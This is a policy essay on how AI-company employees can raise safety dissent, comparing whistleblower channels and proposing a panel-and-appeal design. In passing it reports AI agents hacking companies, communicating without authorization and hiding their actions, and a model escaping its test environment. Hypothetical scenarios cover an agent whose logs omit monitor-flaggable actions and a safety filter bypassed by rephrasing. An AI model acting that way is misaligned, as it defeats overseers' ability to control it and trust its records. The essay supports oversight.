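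To file a report at Anthropic, the biologist would have to argue that the test violated a commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates on catastrophic risks, so it would cover a test for help with pathogens. But a poor test isn't a violation if the policy leaves its design to the staff's judgment. The report would also go to an officer who may already have accepted the test. The biologist could post her criticism in the forum without alleging a violation, though Anthropic describes the forum as a place for suggestions.

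Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports. A good reviewer might notice the textbook questions even if the biologist never complained, but would be judging the company's report and might never hear her reasons.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It relies on Google's code of conduct, which gives employees and the extended workforce several ways to raise concerns and bars retaliation. Google told the institute about internal rules on investigations, timeframes and confidentiality, but outsiders can't read them. When the institute asked other developers, neither xAI nor the Chinese developer Z.ai pointed to a published policy, according to its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

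None of these companies appears to have published how many reports it receives, how many concern AI safety, or what came of them. AIWI advises insiders to find out, before they report anything, whether their company measures how well its reporting system performs and shares the results, which for now would mean asking a colleague.

### What the law requires

California's *SB 53*, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can also report violations of the law's other requirements, such as those on safety plans.

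Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A pathogen could plausibly exceed that, but an AI system that gave a few hundred people bad medical advice might not, even if several of them died.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and give its officers and directors a summary of the disclosures and responses every quarter. These requirements improve on a voluntary policy. The biologist's concern would reach OpenAI's directors in some form even if Compliance saw no reason to escalate it, and OpenAI couldn't leave her waiting indefinitely for news.

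Fewer people can use the channel than the law's supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The biologist would probably qualify because her job is to test for such risks, but a programmer on another team who noticed the same flaw might not.

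The law also lets the company decide how to investigate. It requires a "reasonable" process, but not independent experts, a deadline for a decision or an appeal. A developer could send the biologist monthly updates for a year and never tell her whether textbook questions were enough.

California should eventually produce the first public figures on how often employees use these channels. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymized totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The totals will leave out concerns that employees raise only inside their companies, which are probably most concerns.

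SB 53 was still law in October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covered it alongside newer laws in New York and Illinois. Congress could weaken it. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." A court might have to decide whether that would cover a rule about employee reporting.

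In Europe, the biologist could report directly to a regulator. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in late November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people with a professional connection to those companies can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to answer questions and follow their report's progress.

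*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use the tool. That is a much wider group than California's. Anyone without such a connection has to use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details.

The EU tool is for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The biologist could argue that a weak test breaches the act. Her argument would at least reach officials who don't work for the company and can take action against it. But the AI Office would be deciding whether to enforce the law, and it could find too little evidence to open a case without judging the test.

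The United States has no equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the must-pass annual defense bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The act would protect people who use whatever channels exist, inside or outside the company, but wouldn't require anyone to set up a new one.

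SB 53 lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. EU protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The federal bill would protect AI workers who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no law has been broken.

### AI work at DOE's laboratories

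DOE's laboratories also work on AI. Under the Genesis Mission, which an executive order started in November 2025, DOE is combining its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. It has signed agreements to collaborate with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Laboratory staff who object to a judgment about one of these systems can use the ECP. Employees of the AI companies probably can't, unless their employer also holds a DOE contract or subcontract. When a laboratory partners with an AI company, two people in the same meeting could therefore share a concern that only one of them can take to DOE's concerns office.

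The ECP accepts almost any sincere objection, while the cancelled DPO order required a technical dispute over an existing position and a significant risk to safety, health or the environment. No public record shows anyone filing a DPO about an AI system, so how the order would have applied to one can be judged only from its wording.

**A disputed biological-risk evaluation.** Suppose the biologist works at a national laboratory that tests models for DOE. Her objection would have had a fair chance as a DPO because the laboratory's report is a stated position, the dispute is technical, and an outbreak would harm public health.

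The main counterargument is that the harm would come from someone deliberately misusing the model. DOE generally treats deliberate harm as a security matter, and the DPO process did not cover security. A strict DPO Manager might have rejected the case for that reason, or because nobody could estimate the probability of an attack, though a lenient one could have accepted it. The ECP also covers security, so the biologist wouldn't need to win this argument there.

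Suppose a laboratory gives its chemists an AI assistant with a filter meant to block help with chemical weapons, and one chemist finds that rephrasing a question gets past it. The ECP would accept this concern immediately. It would not yet qualify as a DPO, because nobody has disagreed with her. If her managers then decided that the filter was good enough, she would have a decision to challenge, but she would face the same objection that misuse is a security matter.

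The answer changes if the model controls equipment. Suppose it runs a robot that mixes chemicals, and a safeguard is supposed to stop it from combining two that react violently. A dispute over whether that safeguard works would be very close to DOE's example of a proper DPO, which involved a chlorine release.

**Signs that a model evades monitoring.** A researcher notices that an AI agent's logs leave out some of its actions, mostly ones a monitoring program would have flagged. Her manager blames a software fault. He may be right, but she has good reason to press him. NPR reported that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorization and tried to hide what they had done.

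This concern fits the ECP. It would have been the hardest of the three to file as a DPO, because she can't point to anyone the missing log entries are likely to hurt. She would have needed the agent to be running something dangerous to file one.

The ECP might be slow to deal with it, though. Hanford's staff, for example, would probably put gaps in a log in their lowest category, which allows 20 working days for an evaluation, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time. The staff would also need a specialist to tell evasion from a software fault, and the obvious person to ask may be on the team that built the agent.

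| Concern | ECP | DPO order, before it was cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed biological-risk evaluation | Fits | Probably fits, unless DOE treats misuse as a security matter |
| Weakness in safeguards | Fits | Fits if managers have rejected the concern and the model could cause an accident |
| Signs of evading monitoring | Fits | Probably doesn't fit, unless the model controls something dangerous |

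Even an accepted DPO would have been an awkward way to settle these disputes. DOE divided its DPO Managers by type of facility, and an AI model isn't a facility. The 18-week schedule was also long for a technology in which companies often replace a model within months, so a panel could have found a test inadequate just as the laboratory stopped using the model.

### Hotlines and technical decisions

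Misconduct hotline staff find out what happened and whether it broke a rule. Resolving a technical dispute requires an expert to judge which argument is better, and someone with authority to act on that judgment or explain why they won't.

OpenAI's route for safety concerns falls between these. Its staff consult experts, and a concern can reach people with the power to delay a model. But the staff's task is to check how the company made its decision, and they can finish it without saying whether the decision was right.

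| Arrangement | Type | What the filer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Hotline | An investigation and some account of the outcome |
| OpenAI, AI safety concerns | Review of how the company decided | Word that the review has ended |
| Anthropic, anonymous channel | Hotline for breaches of its own policy | An inquiry into whether there was a breach |
| Google's code of conduct | Hotline | An investigation under unpublished rules |
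| SB 53 | Hotline required by law | Monthly updates |
| EU tool | Hotline to a regulator | Updates, and possibly enforcement |
| Federal bill | Legal protection, with no new channel | A remedy for retaliation, if it passes |
| DOE's ECP | Broad hotline | A finding, such as "substantiated" |
| DOE's DPO process | Technical decision | A written decision after a panel's review, with an appeal, until DOE cancelled it |

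A hotline suits some AI concerns. If the biologist found that a colleague had deleted the model's most dangerous answers before scoring the test, most of these channels would suit her, and an investigator could recover the files. But only the DPO process would have required an answer on the merits to an honest disagreement about textbook questions, and she would first have had to persuade DOE that a pathogen made with a model's help was a safety problem.

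## What a channel for AI-risk dissent would need

The NRC's program comes closest to what people working on AI would need, but only the agency's employees and contractors can use it. The channels at AI companies can hide a worker's name but don't put the worker's argument before a panel of experts. DOE's DPO process provided a panel but required the person filing to give their name.

| | DOE's ECP | DOE's DPO process, until August 2026 | NRC's DPO program (2023 rules, 2026 targets) | OpenAI's review of AI safety concerns | California's SB 53 channel |
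|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Almost any sincere concern | Technical disputes on environment, safety or health | Settled NRC positions | Possible harm from OpenAI's technology | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law |
| Anonymity | Yes | No | Confidential, through a manager | Yes | Yes |
| Who reviews | Concerns office, or an organization it chooses | One or more experts | Normally three experts | Compliance staff with experts | Up to the company |
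| Who decides | Concerns office | Senior DOE official | Head of the office in dispute | Company managers or leaders | The company |
| Deadline | Goal of 90 calendar days | 90 working days | Target of 11 to 21 business days | None stated | None, but monthly updates |
| Outside appeal | None | None | None | None | None |
| Publication | No case files | None | Some case files | None | From 2027, yearly totals of reports to the state |

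Workers under all of these arrangements can also complain to an outside body, but the table doesn't list that as an appeal because the body doesn't have to rule on the technical argument.

### What people have proposed

The best-known proposal is the open letter of June 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

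- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never to use vested equity as a threat
- to set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- to let employees raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

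Seven people signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" by name and six signed anonymously. Four of the anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI. One signatory, Saunders, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should let people raise concerns without having to trust the company alone to handle them properly.

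The independent organization is the most useful part of the proposal, because a board usually lacks expertise and a regulator may lack both expertise and staff. But the signatories only asked for somewhere to send a concern, and didn't ask for a deadline for answering it or for the company to wait for the answer.

In a later proposal, Sayidali and colleagues support the federal whistleblower bills, which would stop companies from forcing employees into private arbitration. The version in the defense bill would also cover contractors. These rules would mainly help people whose employers have already punished them.

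Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Specific claims would also help dissenters, because a claim like "the model cannot break into a defended company network" is much easier to dispute than a general assurance that the risk is low.

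### A definition that covers tests and forecasts

Employees who think their company has underestimated a danger often have nothing illegal to report. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's president wrote in August that the company had underestimated its models' hacking skills, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. An employee who had said so in June would have been right but could not have named a broken rule.

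The channel should accept objections to judgments about what a model can do, whether a safeguard would hold, or whether the next model will stay below a danger threshold. It should also accept complaints that a conclusion goes further than the evidence, even if the conclusion may be true. For example, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 judgment about how far its models could automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its original review, METR (2026) thought it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, but it accepted the overall conclusion.

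DOE's definition of a DPO is a good starting point, with one change. It required a "reasonable probability" of significant harm, but for AI that probability is often what is in dispute. It would be better to ask the filer for a plausible route to serious harm and for the evidence that would change her mind. Asking for that evidence matters most for forecasts. If she thinks the next model will cross a threshold, she should have to name a test that would show it by a certain date.

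A definition this broad invites frivolous filings. When the NRC had roughly 2,700 employees, it received only three or four DPOs a year under a fairly broad definition. That is reassuring, though fear or ignorance of the process may have kept the number down. AI researchers enjoy arguing in public and might file more. The company could adopt DOE's rule against reopening a settled issue without significant new information, and let a screener return filings that make no checkable claim. The screener should not be allowed to reject a filing as unimportant, because managers would have rejected Peck's objection at Diablo Canyon for that reason.

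### A hidden name and a real conversation

A channel for AI-risk dissent should use a go-between to pass questions between the panel and the filer, as the NRC does. The go-between should work outside the company, so that managers can't get the filer's name just by asking.

Keeping a filer anonymous is hard at an AI company because the company can see who opened which test results. If the panel asks for only the twelve files she relied on, anyone with access to the logs can work out who she is. The panel should therefore request the whole record of an evaluation every time. Even this won't hide a filer who ran tests that nobody else ran, and the go-between should warn her of that before she files.

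Companies will worry that a go-between, or any outside expert, will make leaks more likely. The worry is fair, since a description of how a company trains its models could be worth a great deal to a rival. Saunders separates such trade secrets from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Most disputes about a test would involve this other information. A working channel could also reduce leaks, since the signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, before going public.

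A company can also use rules against leaks to get rid of people. OpenAI accused Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024, of leaking. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #8* that, if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete, the accusation was at best a pretext, because it was the worst thing found in a search of all his communications. A company should therefore state in writing what a filer may show to whom, and agree that sending material through the channel never counts as a leak.

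### Reviewers with no stake in the release

A reviewer should have no part in the decision to release the model and own no shares in the company. Excluding shareholders would rule out much of the staff at a company that pays people partly in equity. But a reviewer with as much equity as Kokotajlo had would know that a delay could reduce its value.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already applies this standard to outside evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for outside assessors that cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Neither company seems to have a similar rule for employees who review a colleague's objection.

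An independent panel is hard to staff because the people who understand a new model best are the ones who built it. A panel of three could have two outsiders, one of them from the filer's list, and one employee from another team who holds as few company shares as practicable. The people who designed the disputed test should explain it to the panel but have no vote. Even the outsiders may have friends at the company, since the field is small. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The panel should disclose such ties to the filer and let her object to a member, which DOE never allowed.

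A deeper problem is that the experts have no agreed standards. A structural engineer can check a wall against a building code, but no code specifies how hard a tester must try before concluding that a model can't do something. Even careful reviewers with a lot of data produce wide ranges of estimates. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate based on a benchmark index ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR did the analysis.

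This is a good reason to give a panel a narrow question. A panel usually can't say how dangerous a model is, but it can often say whether a test supports a specific claim. It should also be free to find that the evidence supports neither side. The company would then have to admit that it is deciding under uncertainty, which is more honest than calling the test a pass.

### Three weeks before a release

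Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Monday, March 22, 2027. In testing, the model tried 20 times to break into a simulated company network, with $50 of computing per attempt, and failed every time. The company's draft safety report therefore states that the model cannot break into such a network.

An engineer thinks the budget was too small. When she gave the model $500 per attempt, it got in on two of five tries. She adds that 20 failures don't prove much, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail 20 times in a row about 12 percent of the time. Her manager replies that five tries prove even less and that few attackers would spend so much. Both have a point. She files her objection on Monday, March 1.

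The dates under DOE's 90-working-day schedule are the latest it allows at each step, ignoring public holidays and assuming that DOE would accept the case. The shorter schedule is invented.

| Step | DOE's timetable | Shorter timetable | What the shorter step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener accepts the case | March 15 | March 2 | Some weak cases get through |
| Company names the decision-maker | April 5 | March 2 | The company must choose someone in advance |
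| Panel starts work | April 19 | March 3 | Fees for a standing pool of experts, and less choice of members |
| Panel reports | June 14 | March 15 | 24 days of expert time, with room for only one round of tests |
| Decision | July 5 | March 17 | Two days for a senior manager to read and decide |
| Engineer appeals | August 23 | March 19 | Two days to write the appeal |
| Appeal decision | October 25 | March 26 | An outside body on call, and a release four days late |

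Under DOE's timetable, the company releases the model a week after the screener accepts the case, before anyone has named a decision-maker. The first decision comes 15 weeks after the release and the appeal decision 31 weeks after it. The NRC's new target is much faster, but the decision would come between March 16 and March 30, which could still be after the release.

On the shorter timetable, three experts work full time for eight days. They repeat the test 20 times at $500 per attempt, or $10,000 in total. If the model fails every time, the engineer was probably unlucky in her five tries or set up the test differently, and the company can release on schedule with a stronger report. If the model gets in seven times, the sentence in the safety report is wrong. The company then has five days to correct it and decide whether to add safeguards, switch off some features or wait.

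Because the process is shortened, the panel can check only one thing. Eight days is enough to rerun a hacking test, but a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices grow a virus could take months. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for over eleven weeks, nearly six times as much work as this panel would do. When a question needs that long, the panel should report by the deadline on whether the existing evidence is good enough to justify releasing the model, and leave the larger study for afterward.

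Employees should also be able to file well before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. If the engineer could have objected to the $50 budget when colleagues wrote the test plan in January, nobody would have needed to hurry in March. The deadline should therefore be the first use, internal or public, that depends on the disputed judgment.

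### Power to hold the model

DOE let disputed work continue unless an Under Secretary stopped it, but an AI company should pause disputed work by default. The pause would start when the screener accepts a case, cover only the disputed use, and end with the final decision or on a fixed date. The chief executive could lift it by signing a statement of reasons, which would go to whoever hears appeals.

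The cost of a hold depends on how long the process takes. Suppose each day of delay loses the company $2 million in sales. A hold on DOE's timetable would cost $210 million by the first decision and $434 million by the end of an appeal, and no company would agree to that. On the shorter timetable, the hold costs nothing if nobody appeals and $8 million if the engineer does. If the panel finds a flaw that takes two more weeks to fix, the company loses another $28 million, but that loss should be attributed to the flaw rather than the channel.

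Companies will object that their competitors won't wait. But a four-day delay seems unlikely to decide a race, and leading developers have publicly accepted much longer ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to slow down, and that OpenAI had put the training of its strongest models on hold. Those pledges are voluntary, though, and a company that holds a finished model because of one employee accepts a delay that its rivals may not. The fairest fix would be to apply the same rule to every large developer, through a law or an agreement like the one AI executives signed at the White House in September.

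An employee could also misuse the hold by saving an objection for the week of a release. If the employee had clearly known about the problem for months and had no good reason to wait, the screener could accept the case without a hold. The hold rule should be strictest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. The company can't take back weights that people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, even if it can't undo the harm already done.

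### Who could hear an appeal

A regulator is the obvious choice to hear dissent about AI risk, because it can order a company to stop and the company can't dismiss it. No American regulator has this job, and none is likely to get it soon, since senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. The EU's AI Office comes closer, but its role is to decide whether a company broke the law. A regulator would also need staff who can judge a hacking test within a week. Having the right experts may not be enough, since the DNFSB had suitable engineers for nuclear sites and still lost most of its members and much of its access.

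The company's board already has the authority to stop a release, has access to all the company's secrets, and could meet within a day. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could start taking appeals immediately if the company let filers write to it directly. But directors are responsible for the company's business, get most of their information from managers, and seldom have the expertise to choose between two experts. Black's dismissal at Savannah River also shows the risk of relying on direct access to the top.

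Outside evaluators have the expertise. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees nearly the same access to its systems as an employee. The company supplied equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can't veto what METR publishes, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR has shown that it will disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

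But METR can't make Anthropic do anything. Gyges argues that METR lacks the staff for the job and has only as much authority over the company as the company allows. He is right about the authority, because an embedded evaluator has no legal powers like a bank examiner's and can only publish, and the company can end the arrangement. METR took no payment for its assessment apart from free use of the models. That protects its independence but wouldn't pay for people to be on call for appeals.

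OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months with scoped access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which is quite close to the work of an appeal. METR will look for misbehavior in one large training run. Goodfire, the other assessor, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so it would be a poor judge of a dispute among those researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the access fell short of what chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

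Under one of the terms, Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a test was inadequate, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, though Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators at all after October's firings. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that one of the three fired researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's audit of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR.

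None of the three bodies could do the job alone, but they could divide it. An outside evaluator would have four days to make a technical finding. The board would have one more day to accept it or reject it in writing, and a rejection would go to a regulator. A fund that all the large developers pay into should pay the evaluators, so that no company could punish a finding by cutting their budget. Neither METR nor OpenAI's assessors have listed hearing employees' disputes among their announced tasks, so the companies would have to add it.

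### Records that outsiders can read

A channel for AI-risk dissent should follow the NRC's example of publishing case files, but AI companies would have stronger reasons for secrecy, because a full account of a biological evaluation might help someone make a weapon.

Recent evaluations show some ways to handle confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions, disclosed the redactions, and described in general terms the evidence it couldn't discuss in detail. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

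Readers of a redacted report have to take much of it on trust, especially when it covers a dispute between two people, because the redacted part may be the part they disagreed about. The company should at least publish the disputed claim, a short version of each side's argument, the panel's vote, the decision and the dates. Someone other than the deciding official should choose what to remove. The NRC made the mistake of leaving that choice to the deciding official. Publication could wait six months, by which time most details of a test would be worth less to a rival. With only a few cases a year, colleagues might still recognize the filer, so she should see the summary first and be able to ask for changes that hide her identity.

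### Asking people whether they would speak

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but someone could ask her colleagues what they concluded and whether they would still speak up.

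An AI company should hire an outside firm to survey its employees, as GAO wanted DOE to do. Twice a year, the firm should ask every employee whether they disagreed with a judgment about a model's dangers, whether they told anyone, and if not, why. The firm should publish the response rate along with the answers.

Safety teams are small, which limits what a survey can report. If five people work on biological risks and one of them is afraid, publishing the team's results would come close to naming her. The firm could combine teams and report nothing for groups of fewer than ten, but this would hide a problem that affects only one team. It could also pool results with other companies, which would let employees compare their own workplace with the rest.

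### When the work is classified

Several parts of this design don't work for classified projects. Suppose the engineer tests a model for a weapons laboratory on a copy of a real military network. Every reviewer would need a security clearance and an official need to see the information. Clearances can take months, so the shorter timetable works only if the experts in the pool have them before anyone files. The pool will also be smaller and include more people who depend on the government for work.

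The engineer also can't lawfully send classified results to most outside bodies, including California's attorney general, the EU's AI Office and evaluators without clearance. That leaves inspectors general, members of Congress on the relevant committees, and cleared bodies like the DNFSB. The law already protects some people who take this route. The DPO order cited 50 U.S.C. 2702, which directs the Secretary of Energy to protect employees in DOE's defense work from reprisal for protected disclosures. But the statute doesn't give them anyone to judge a disputed test.

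The best substitute would be a standing panel of cleared experts from other agencies and laboratories, with appeals to an official outside the department that wants to use the model. The panel would keep a full classified record and publish unclassified figures on how many cases it heard, how many it decided for the filer, and how often officials overruled it.
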